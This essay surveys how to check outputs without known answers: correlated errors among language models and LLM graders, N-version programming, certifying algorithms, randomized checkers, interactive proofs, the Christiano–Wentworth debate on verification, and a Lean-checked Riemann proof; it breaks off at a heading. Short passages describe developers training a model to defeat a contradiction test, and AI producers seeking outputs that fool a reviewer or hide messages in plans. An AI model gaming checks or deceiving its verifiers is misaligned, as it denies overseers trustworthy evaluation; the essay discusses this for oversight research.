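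In the experiment, contradictions revealed 30% to 78% of the errors that two models shared in their written answers, after a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes. Up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. The test is therefore quite powerful for one that needs no labels, but it can miss most shared errors.

Developers could also easily make the test uninformative. If they trained a model to always reject one claim in each pair, the test would find almost no contradictions, even if the model often rejected the wrong claim. A low rate of contradictions is therefore only mildly reassuring, and less so if the developers were aiming for it.

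### Independently written programs

A *pseudo-oracle* is a second program written independently to do the same job. Weyuker and a colleague proposed it as a way to test programs that have no oracle. If the two programs give different outputs for the same input, at least one is wrong, and a person can investigate. Cosmologists found the coding errors in CLASS and CAMB this way.

Engineers have used the same idea to make running systems more reliable. In *N-version programming*, several teams write programs from one specification, and the system runs them side by side and uses the majority output. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their results differed too much. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed.

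Some engineers proposed running two versions of a program on a very large number of test cases and assuming the output was correct whenever the versions agreed, so that nobody had to work out the right answers. If each version fails on one input in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both will fail on the same input only one time in a million.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson doubted that the failures would be independent, because people tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult. Their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reports a large test of the assumption in which 27 students at two universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read up to 100 radar points, check 15 geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not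 to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, a different set for each student, before the researchers accepted it.

The researchers ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. A program failed a test if any of its 241 results differed from the 28th program's.

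Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post about the experiment, gives 127 as the number of inputs with joint failures expected if the programs failed independently. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it.

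About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found were in more than one program. One condition required the program to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but sometimes gives the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. Programs from both universities shared faults, so a common teacher does not explain them.

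The study was controversial, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some supporters of N-version programming of misdescribing their work. They had tested one fairly small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience. They claimed only that using several versions might be less reliable than predicted by calculations that assume the versions fail independently, not that it was useless.

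The experiment itself relied on a pseudo-oracle, the reference program. If that program had shared a fault with all 27 others, comparing their outputs would not have revealed it. Knight and Leveson thought this very unlikely and pointed out that such a fault would only strengthen their conclusion.

### The same experiment with coding agents

Independence might be easier to get from machines, since a researcher can choose models from different companies and have them write in different programming languages. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment this way in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to five coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, running 23 models between them. Each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests.

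Of those 48 programs, 27 did not fail on any of the million inputs. But two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Some programs from different agents, in different languages, failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. The programs had to work out whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many of them calculated the circle that passes through all three points. That circle is often larger than necessary. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0) contains them all. A program with this fault might report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6, and a second program with the same fault would give the same wrong answer.

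Voting still helped when Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. The worst group failed 419 times, while the worst single program failed 10,469 times. But if two programs in a group had the circle fault, they outvoted the third even when it was right. So using several versions can make a system more reliable, but their agreement on a particular output is still weak evidence that the output is correct.

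### Language models grading language models

Developers now use language models to grade the outputs of other language models, to compare models and to provide rewards during training. These graders are much cheaper and faster than people. A grader is a kind of pseudo-oracle, so it is useful only to the extent that it is right when the other model is wrong.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. Random choice is a slightly unfair baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others, for people as well as models, but the reason two models make the same mistake hardly matters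 for grading. More accurate models also tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

The researchers then used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. If the true answer is C but the grader answered B, it marks B as correct and C as wrong. As a result, graders overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underestimated the accuracy of stronger ones. The underestimation is a particular problem for anyone who wants to use today's models to grade more capable ones.

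A natural response is to use a panel of graders. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are no longer among the best. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer for each of 1,000 items.

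Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with a standard formula:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of graders and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine graders count as nine independent votes when φ is 0 and as one when φ is 1. The measured correlation was 0.391, so the panel counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of graders with the same correlation would count as 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

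All nine models on the panel were wrong together on 51 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% calculated for independent graders. Its majority vote was right on 72.0% of all items, and the best single model on 71.8%. On two similar sets of questions, the best single model beat the panel. People disagree on some of the items, so these figures probably exaggerate how often the graders were actually wrong.

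Newer models also tend to make the same mistakes as one another. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave 5,003 grading decisions to three language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and to Jev, a much cheaper and very different model that outputs only a probability for each permitted grade. When Jev gave a high probability to a wrong grade, the language models gave the same wrong grade 96% of the time, whereas about 50% would be expected if the errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies also repeated those errors.

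The graders also shared a bias. Jev and all three language models gave lower grades on average than people did on six of the seven sets of work that people had rated on a scale. For essays by learners of English, the graders' agreement with each other was 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but their agreement with the human ratings was only 0.18. Judging the graders only by their agreement with each other would therefore have made them seem much better than they were.

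This does not prove that the models judged essays badly, because the human raters may have followed conventions missing from the models' instructions. Perplexity's Decider, another inexpensive model, matched the human grade for about half of the learners' essays, roughly as often as the human raters matched each other. The three language models matched it for 14% to 30%. Whichever explanation is right, the graders' agreement with each other could not have revealed that their grades differed from the human ones.

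### How much agreement is worth

Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for how often two graders will both accept a false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each grader accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If one grader accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%, both would accept the same false claim only 0.5% of the time if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.25, close to what Gorbett and colleagues measured, that rises to about 2.1%. If the weaker grader also accepted every false claim that the better one accepts, it would be 5%, and adding the weaker grader would catch no more false claims.

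The formula also shows why choosing models from different families may not help much. When Gorbett and colleagues used the models' internal activations instead of their written answers to judge claims, pairing different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the activations. It may therefore be better to choose a grader for its accuracy than for how different it is.

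There is a reasonable case for relying on agreement between models in some tasks. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) proposes giving a problem to several independently trained models and taking the most common answer, and argues that this can work better than a model trained to score the steps of a solution. This is most plausible when a problem has one right answer and many wrong ones. If three models independently work out that a number is 7,413, they probably didn't all get there by unrelated mistakes. But they could have made the same mistake, and the paper treats differences between the models' errors as decisive.

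In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), groups of models reached almost total agreement on a disguised version of a well-known reasoning problem, but most of the answers they agreed on were wrong.

A contradiction between two outputs is much stronger evidence of error than agreement is of correctness. If two outputs can't both be right, at least one is wrong, whatever the tester knows about the task and however similar the systems are. If they agree, they may both be right or share a mistake, and she can't find out which by adding more systems that make the same mistake. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend checking each combination of model and grader against some questions with known answers. With a few hundred of these, a tester can estimate how often agreeing outputs are wrong on similar questions. If she has none,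 she can still count contradictions, but this gives only a minimum number of errors.

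## Answers that can be checked without knowing how they were found

For some problems, a tester can check an answer directly instead of comparing it with another system's answer, which may contain the same mistake. Suppose somebody tells her that 8,633 is not a prime number because it equals 89 × 97. Finding those factors by trying one prime after another would take 23 failed attempts before she reached 89, but checking them takes one multiplication. The check works whether the factors came from a mathematician, a neural network or a lucky guess, because a wrong pair would give a different product.

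The two factors are a *certificate*, extra information that comes with an answer and lets someone check it without redoing the work. A certificate saves more work as the number gets longer. A computer can multiply two 300-digit numbers in well under a second, but finding them by trying divisors one by one would take longer than the age of the universe.

Computer scientists put yes-or-no questions of this kind in a class called *NP*. A question is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The class *P* contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Everything in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that some questions in NP are not in P, which would mean that some answers are much harder to find than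 to check.

The definition covers only "yes" answers. For example, a problem might ask whether any choice of true or false values for x and y makes the formula (x or y) and (not-x or y) and (not-y) true. If the answer were yes, the values that made it true would be a certificate, and a tester could check them by substitution. The answer is no, because the last part requires y to be false, and then the first part requires x to be true while the second requires it to be false.

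An argument that a formula has no solution is also a certificate. It can be short for a small formula, but a formula with thousands of variables may need a very long one. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* reports that many solvers for such formulas now output their reasoning step by step, so that a simple program can check each step. Most experts doubt that this reasoning can always be short, because "no" answers to NP questions would then be as easy to certify as "yes" answers.

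### Programs that supply their own evidence

A sorting program must output the same numbers it was given, in an order that never decreases. A tester can check the order in one pass through the list. Checking that the numbers match is about as hard as sorting, but it becomes easy if the program also records each number's position in the input. Given 9, 4, 5, the program would output 4, 5, 9 with the certificate 2, 3, 1, because 4 was second in the input, 5 was third and 9 was first.

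The one-line program that always outputs 1, 2, 3 could not produce a valid certificate for this input, because the input contains no 1. The tester checks the certificate on every run, so she doesn't need a held-back test to catch the program.

An algorithm that outputs a certificate with every answer is a *certifying algorithm*. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, put the number of known ones at more than 100. One of the oldest finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. For 1,071 and 462 it outputs 21, along with the numbers −3 and 7. The tester checks that 21 divides both inputs and that

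21 = (−3 × 1,071) + (7 × 462)

If a program reports that 21 is the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462, and also supplies the numbers −3 and 7, a tester can check the answer with arithmetic. She confirms that 21 divides both numbers and that 21 = −3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462. Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 also divides that sum, so it must divide 21 and can't be larger than 21. She needs to follow that argument, but she does not need to know how the program found −3 and 7, or why such a pair exists for any two numbers.

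Certifying algorithms became a design principle of LEDA, a widely used software library, because of a bug. LEDA included a program that decided whether a network of points and lines could be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. Its programmers had tested it on a small number of networks. In 1993 a researcher sent Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, who ran the project, a network that the program had declared impossible to draw this way, along with a drawing of it that had no crossings. The algorithm was correct and well known, but the program implemented it incorrectly, and they took some days to find the mistake. McConnell and colleagues add that users had been willing to accept the program's bare "no" partly because the algorithm had a good reputation.

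Mehlhorn and Näher decided that a program should prove its answers in a way that users can easily check. When the program answered "yes", a network can be drawn without crossings, it already supplied the drawing. To prove a "no", they used a theorem that Kazimierz Kuratowski proved around 1930. He showed that every network that cannot be drawn without crossings contains one of two small patterns, possibly with extra points along the lines. One pattern has five points, each joined to all the others. The other has two groups of three points, with each point joined to all three in the other group. When the new program answered "no", it showed users where one of these patterns was in the network.

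A user then has to understand only why the pattern rules out a drawing. For the five-point pattern, the proof is short. In any drawing of a connected network without crossings, the number of points plus the number of regions equals the number of lines plus two, so five points and ten lines would give seven regions. But each region has at least three lines around it, and each line borders at most two regions, so ten lines can form at most six regions. Only the programmers need the harder half of Kuratowski's theorem, which says that every network that can't be drawn without crossings contains one of the two patterns.

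Testers must still trust the program or procedure on which a verification finally rests, called the *trusted checker*, but it is well understood and much smaller than the program being checked. Even a short checker can be wrong. In *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms*, Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2011) report finding an error in one from a book on LEDA. They illustrate the checker's task with a dating service that wants to arrange as many dates as possible, with nobody going on more than one. The certificate is a set of labels that proves an upper limit on the number of dates. For example, if every possible couple includes either Ben or Eve, there can't be more than two dates.

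The published checker compared the number of dates with the limit but did not check that nobody had two dates. A faulty program could have sent Ben on both dates, and the checker would have accepted the result as the best possible. Alkassar and colleagues wrote a new checker and used other software to help prove that it was correct. Proving the same of the program that arranges the dates would have been far harder.

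A rejected certificate is less informative than an accepted one, because the answer may be wrong, or it may be right and the program made a mistake in the evidence. The user should distrust the output in either case.

### Checking with random questions

Many programs output only an answer. A tester can sometimes check that answer with randomly chosen tests, as the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds showed in 1977 for the multiplication of square matrices (tables of numbers).

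To multiply two matrices A and B, a computer combines each row of A with each column of B, multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Suppose a program has to multiply these two:

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

The bottom-right entry of the product is 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50, and the whole product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. But the program has a bug and outputs C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]].

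The tester could redo the multiplication. Freivalds' check is quicker. She picks a random list of zeros and ones, r, with one entry for each column. She multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C multiplied by r. If AB = C, then A(Br) and Cr must be equal. With two columns there are four possible choices of r:

| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | equal |
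| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | equal |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | error found |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | error found |

Two of the four choices expose the error, so one round has a 50% chance of finding it. For larger matrices, the chance is still at least 50%. If C is wrong, then AB − C has at least one nonzero entry. Call it d, and suppose it is in column j. In the row containing d, the tester's two results differ by d times the jth entry of r, plus a sum that doesn't involve that entry. Changing the jth entry from 0 to 1 therefore changes the difference by d, so at most one of the two values can make the difference zero. Since the tester picks between them at random, the chance of exposing the error is at least 50%.

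If she repeats the check k times, choosing a new r each time, the chance that she misses an error is at most 1 in 2ᵏ. In each round she multiplies a matrix by a list three times, which takes about 3n² small multiplications for matrices with n rows. When n is 1,000, twenty rounds take about 60 million small multiplications, compared with a billion for computing the product by the schoolbook method, and the chance of missing an error is less than one in a million.

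This is a much better guarantee than a second program or a panel of graders can give, because the probability comes only from the tester's own random choices, so she doesn't have to assume anything about which mistakes the program tends to make. The guarantee holds even if someone designed C to fool her, as long as he couldn't predict r. If he knew she would pick (1, 0), he could put any numbers in the right-hand column without being caught.

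Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan generalised the idea. A *program checker* takes a program, one input and a confidence level k. As Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, set out Blum's definition, the checker must meet two conditions:

- If the program is right on every input, the checker outputs "correct" with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.
- If the program is wrong on this input, the checker outputs "buggy" with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.

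The checker may accept or reject a program that is right on this input but wrong on some others. A checker could meet both conditions by running a correct program and comparing the answers, so Kompella and Adleman also require checking to be faster than solving the problem, not counting time spent running the program being checked.

One checker tests programs that calculate the remainder when aᵇ is divided by m, which many encryption systems use. It relies on the rule that aᵇ × aᶠ = aᵇ⁺ᶠ. Suppose a program outputs 4 as the remainder of 3⁵ divided by 7, when the right answer is 5. The checker picks a random f, say 2, and runs the program on 3² and 3⁷. The program correctly outputs 2 and 3. But 4 × 2 = 8, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. The remainder should match the program's output of 3 for 3⁷, so the program has a bug.

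So far this is a metamorphic test, with the same weakness as the tests of the sine function. A program that always outputs 1 would pass, since 1 × 1 = 1. Kompella and Adleman fix this by adding an earlier stage. The checker calculates the smallest cases itself, then uses them to test the program on exponents up to twice as long. It repeats this until it has good evidence that the program is right for at least five in six exponents of the relevant size, and then applies the rule to the answer in question. Doubling the length of the exponent roughly doubles the work of computing the answer by the usual method, but adds only one more level to the checker's tests.

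### Questioning a stronger prover

In an *interactive proof*, a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover that has much more and may be trying to deceive it. Suppose the prover claims that two networks are different, meaning that relabelling the points of one could never turn it into the other. If they were the same, the prover could show which points match. It is less obvious how to prove that no matching exists, since a network with only 20 points has more than two quintillion possible relabellings.

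To test a claim that two networks are different, the verifier secretly picks one at random, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which network the shuffled copy came from. If the networks are different, a strong enough prover can always tell. If they are the same, the copy contains no information about which one the verifier picked, so the prover can only guess, with a half chance of being right. A false claim has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing twenty rounds in a row. A research grant abstract listed on Grantome proposed turning this into a program checker, with the program under test as the prover.

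Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs exist for every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is whether one side can force a win within a limited number of moves in a chess-like game on a board of any size. In principle, a weak player could become convinced that a position is winning without following the play. Ordinary chess engines output a move and a score but no such proof, and producing one could take vastly more computation than choosing a good move.

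A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces the verifier that a claim is true while revealing nothing about why. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* mentions that companies could use such proofs to offer an algorithm as a service while keeping parts of it secret. For example, a hospital could get a proof that a company had run the agreed model on a scan. The proof would not establish whether the patient had pancreatic cancer, because it covers only the model's calculation.

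### When an opaque model supplies the idea

All these methods need a precise claim to check. Scientists often start without one, and an opaque model can help them find one. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), the philosopher Eamon Duede applies an old distinction between the *context of discovery*, in which people come up with an idea, and the *context of justification*, in which they show that it is right. He argues that opacity does no harm if scientists use a network only in the context of discovery.

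His best example comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops tangled in space. Mathematicians suspected that a knot's geometry was related to an algebraic quantity called its signature, but the suspicion was too vague to prove. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing, so some relationship probably existed. They then measured which inputs most affected the network's errors, and three stood out.

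From these three the mathematicians defined a new quantity, the natural slope, and guessed how it was related to the signature. They looked for awkward knots that would break the rule, found some, and corrected it. The result is a theorem. For some constant c and every knot K of a certain large class (the hyperbolic knots),

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

where σ is the signature and vol and inj are two further geometric measurements. The proof does not mention the network. If the network's predictions had been accidents of its training data, the theorem would still be true.

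Duede argues that the mathematicians did not need to look inside the network, even if measuring the effect of each input counts as doing so. They understood the inputs from the start, Duede says, and could have found the important ones by training on different combinations, which would only have taken longer.

Duede's second example is less clear-cut. Geophysicists trained a network to predict where aftershocks would follow an earthquake. On a ranking measure where chance scores 0.5, it scored 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory. They then compared its predictions with known physical quantities and found that three of these, which researchers had not thought relevant, explained nearly all the variation in the predictions. Duede considers a theory that uses these quantities justified on its own merits, because it fits basic physics and predicts aftershocks better than the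 old one. But a theory of earthquakes can't be proved like a theorem about knots, so its support has to come from further earthquakes, which take time to occur.

Duede does not extend his argument to cases where the model's output is itself the finding, such as his example of protein structures. A biologist who uses a predicted structure to decide which experiment to run is in the context of discovery. If she publishes the structure as a fact about the protein, she needs some other reason to believe it, and Duede thinks the model's good record on past cases is not enough by the standards of most sciences.

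### Is checking always easier than finding?

People often generalize from factoring and similar cases that verifying is easier than generating. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), has defended this claim with everyday examples: reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into committing it, and people can tell that software is useful to them even when they could not have written it. If the claim holds widely enough, people can delegate work, perhaps including alignment research, to systems more capable than themselves.

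Another alignment researcher, John Wentworth, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* against the idea that verification is generally easier. He thinks people get this intuition from problems in NP, whose answers are easy to verify. He concedes that verification is easier than generation when answers are easy to verify, but considers this a much less impressive claim.

His counterexample is a program that *halts*, meaning it eventually stops. Such programs are easy to write, but Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it halts. If a program H could do this, someone could write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite, looping forever if H outputs "halts" and stopping if H outputs "runs forever". H would then be wrong about D, so no such H can exist.

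"Harder" can mean that a task takes more time or that no method can do it at all. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato compared finding true statements about a program with checking proposed ones. They proved that when there are only finitely many possible statements, a method for either task yields a method for the other. Somebody who can check statements can go through all the candidates and keep those that pass. There may be far too many candidates to try in practice, but finding is still possible in principle whenever checking is.

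Several people who commented on Wentworth's post thought the contest was unfair to the verifier. She gets an arbitrary program with no explanation, while the person who wrote it probably knows why it halts, perhaps because it contains no loops, and could have told her. One commenter offered what he thought was a better example, a number that is the product of exactly two primes. Such a number is easy to make by multiplying two large primes, but hard to recognise from the number alone. Here too, the maker has the factors and can hand them over. Both examples suggest that a tester should demand a certificate along with the output, because it is easy to produce at the time and may be very hard to reconstruct later.

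Christiano's reply to Wentworth is similar. If he asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that is 6.0000001 inches, he needs very precise instruments to check it, but he can ask for a taller pile instead. If he asks for a program that halts and can't tell whether the one he gets halts, he can send it back. A verifier who may reject unclear outputs doesn't need to be able to judge every possible output.

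A tester can send back work that is not clear enough to check. Most websites have a similar rule. They don't let visitors post raw HTML, the code that web pages consist of, because it is hard to tell whether a given piece of it is harmless. Instead, they accept a much simpler notation in which harmful posts are easier to rule out. This limits what visitors can post, and sending work back has a similar drawback. The tester will reject some correct outputs, and for a hard enough problem there may be no answer that she would find clear.

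Wentworth sees a bigger problem when the producer of an output wants to deceive the tester. It will look for outputs that seem clear to her but are wrong, and she won't send those back. Training on a reviewer's approval can also favour such outputs, even without any intent to deceive.

Christiano argues that a flaw is easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out. It may be extremely hard to tell whether a large program has a security hole, since an attacker could have hidden one anywhere. But if an AI system claims to have found a hole, it can describe the attack, and a person can run it to see whether it works. He looked at results from a competition for writing innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly after somebody showed them where it was. He asked for examples of attacks that remained hard to recognise even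 after being pointed out.

The shortage of examples did not persuade Wentworth, because if nobody can recognise a flaw even when it is pointed out, people would rarely notice such flaws however common they were. He mentioned jury trials, where jurors often seem unable to tell which lawyer has found the real flaw in the other's case. Jury trials are poor evidence for either side, though, since jurors may misunderstand or ignore the legal standard. Christiano proposed looking for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm, and studying fields in which the truth eventually becomes known. That seems the better approach because it replaces a question about undetectable flaws with one that people can answer by measurement.

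### Claims about every input

A stronger objection to relying on flaws that somebody points out is that confirming any number of them doesn't establish that none remain. One commenter on the post described a loop in which an AI system reports a problem, people fix it, and the system reports the next one. People can confirm each report, but they want to reach a point where nothing is wrong. When the reports stop, there may be no problems left, or there may still be problems the system can't find.

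The claim that a program fails on some input has a certificate, namely that input, but the claim that it works on every input may have no short certificate because it covers all inputs, often infinitely many. Another commenter made the same point about plans. Someone who finds a dangerous hidden message in a plan can show it to others, but seeing the plan does not make it easy to verify that there is no such message.

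Some claims about every possible case have short certificates. For example, the numbers −3 and 7 are enough to prove that no number above 21 divides both 1,071 and 462, because any number that divides both must also divide −3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462, which is 21. The claim that a certain network can't be drawn without crossings also has a short certificate. These certificates work because of theorems that reduce a claim about every possibility to a few facts a person can check, and no comparable theorem is available for a claim like "this essay misleads nobody". The tester doesn't have to understand how a program found its answer, but somebody must have understood the problem well enough to know what would count as proof.

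Wentworth returned to the subject with more ordinary examples in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He would like to know which fridge best serves his long-term values, but he has no idea how to write a test for that. If he is one of a hundred people who each build one part of a product and the product fails, he may not be able to tell even afterwards whether his part was at fault. A contractor who sends him code could in principle prove that it does what he wants, but stating precisely what he wants might take as long as writing the code.

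These difficulties are real, but not all of them are computational. A choice of fridge is hard to check because there is no written criterion for success. As a commenter on that post objected, the problem isn't that checking takes too many steps, so a faster computer or a cleverer certificate would not help.

A second commenter objected that Wentworth had changed the claim. Wentworth had complained that his keyboard, his chair and most other things in his house were bad in ways he could not easily notice when he bought them. That is evidence against the claim that verification is easy, but it barely weakens the claim that verification is easier than generation, because making a better chair would be harder still for him. Someone who sits in a chair for five minutes can tell that it holds her weight and feels comfortable, but she may need months to discover that it makes her neck sore.

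For a tester, whether she can check an answer in the time she has usually matters more than whether checking is easier than finding the answer. If a program would take her a century to write and checking it takes a tenth of the effort, she would still need ten years, so she can't practically check it.

Most outputs of AI systems have some properties that are easy to confirm and others that are not:

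| Output | A person can confirm from short evidence | Often has no short evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A program | It fails on a particular input | It has no security holes |
| A timetable | It has no clashes | No other timetable would suit people better |
| A mathematical statement | It is false, given a counterexample | It is true, unless somebody also supplies a proof |
| A summary of a report | A quotation appears in the report | It leaves out nothing important |
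| A plan | It exceeds the budget | It will have no harmful side effects |

The items in the right-hand column are difficult for two different reasons. Some have a clear criterion, but the evidence may take a lot of work to produce. For example, a security hole has a fairly precise definition, and people can sometimes prove that a small enough program has none. Similarly, a mathematical statement can come with a proof that software such as Lean checks line by line. Other items depend on terms such as "important", "harmful" and "suit people better", which have no agreed definition, so people must decide what they mean before anyone can supply a certificate.

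## Machine-checked proofs that no human has read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's language model. Instead of a paper, he released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. The next day the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified that the proof was correct, although nobody could yet explain it from beginning to end.

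Maier reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026) that volunteers counted 175,187 files, which contained around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. He and Claude had drafted a prose version, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he decided not to publish it. Reading it at a page a minute, which is faster than anyone reads mathematics, would take about seventeen months at eight hours a day.

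The hypothesis itself is much shorter. It concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Here s is a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part. The sum has a finite value when the real part of s is greater than 1. Exactly one function equals the sum there and is differentiable at every complex number except 1. This function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have a real part of ½. The positions of the zeros limit how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

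### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a *proof assistant*, software that checks every step of a proof that people or AI systems write as code. Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that a formal proof traces every step back to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such a proof has so many steps that people usually leave the checking to a computer.

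The claim that "p and q" implies "q and p" can be proved in Lean by writing `fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`. Here h stands for a proof of "p and q". Its second half, h.2, proves q, and its first half, h.1, proves p, so together, in that order, they prove "q and p". If the halves were in their original order, Lean would reject the code because there would be a proof of p where a proof of q is needed. Lean only has to check that each piece fits the place where it is used, and that check doesn't depend on what p and q mean.

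Lean's *kernel*, a fairly small program that applies a fixed set of logical rules, makes the final check of a proof. The rest of Lean helps people write proofs. Both it and an AI system that writes proofs can contain mistakes without letting a false theorem through, because everything they produce has to pass the kernel. A formal proof is in effect a very long certificate, and the kernel is the trusted program that checks it.

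An author can leave a gap by typing "sorry" in place of a proof, and Lean will provisionally accept the claim. An author can also declare a new axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. But Lean can list every unproved assumption a theorem depends on, so a reader can check for both.

### Four questions

Eight days before the Riemann proof appeared, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, set out four questions to ask before believing that a theorem is correct because Lean checked it:

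1. Is the formal statement the one that people intended?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid?

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers yes to all four questions. No one had to follow Alpöge's argument to reach these answers, but each answer required people to understand something else.

### Reading the statement

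The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, before Alpöge started. In words, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is ½.

*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) explains how the condition that s is not 1 came to be added. The zeta function has no value at 1. In Lean, though, it is convenient to give every function a value everywhere, so 1/0 is defined as 0, and Mathlib's zeta function got a value at 1 that nobody had chosen. When Loeffler first announced a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, it lacked the condition, and the mathematicians Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed the problem. If the value at 1 had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, and the formal statement would have been false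 whether or not the hypothesis is true. The value is (γ − log 4π)/2, or about −0.977, where γ is Euler's constant, so the omission did not make the statement false.

The mistake did no harm, but its author did not know that when he made it. People noticed that something needed checking only because they knew both the mathematics and Lean's conventions.

Alpöge's release also proves four other statements, three of them about relatives of the zeta function called Dirichlet L-functions. These four are written in the release's own files, so they had not had the same scrutiny as Mathlib's. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, an anonymous web page, goes through all five statements, which total about twenty lines of code. Two of them apply only if the real part of s is greater than 0. If the condition were "at least 0", both would be false, because some of these functions have zeros with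 a real part of exactly 0.

Those lines use names such as "riemannZeta", and someone has to check what they refer to. Loeffler and Stoll's construction of the zeta function is indirect, and a reader could easily miss an error in it. But only one function agrees with the sum and is differentiable everywhere except at 1, so proving these two properties in Lean shows that the construction is correct at every point other than 1. This is much better than testing a sine program against a few symmetries, because a wrong program can pass those tests.

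### Compiling the code

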